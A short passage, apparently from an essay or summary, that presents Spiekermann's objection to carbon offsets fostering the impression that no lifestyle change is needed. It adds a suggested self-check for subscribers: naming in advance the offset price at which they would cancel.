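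Spiekermann objects to the impression that a few cheap offsets are enough and that nobody needs to change how they live. He doesn't conclude that people should stop buying them, since a real reduction is welcome whatever the buyer's motive. A subscriber can guard against that impression by deciding in advance the offset price at which they would cancel. A subscriber who can't name one is probably buying the offset for peace of mind.
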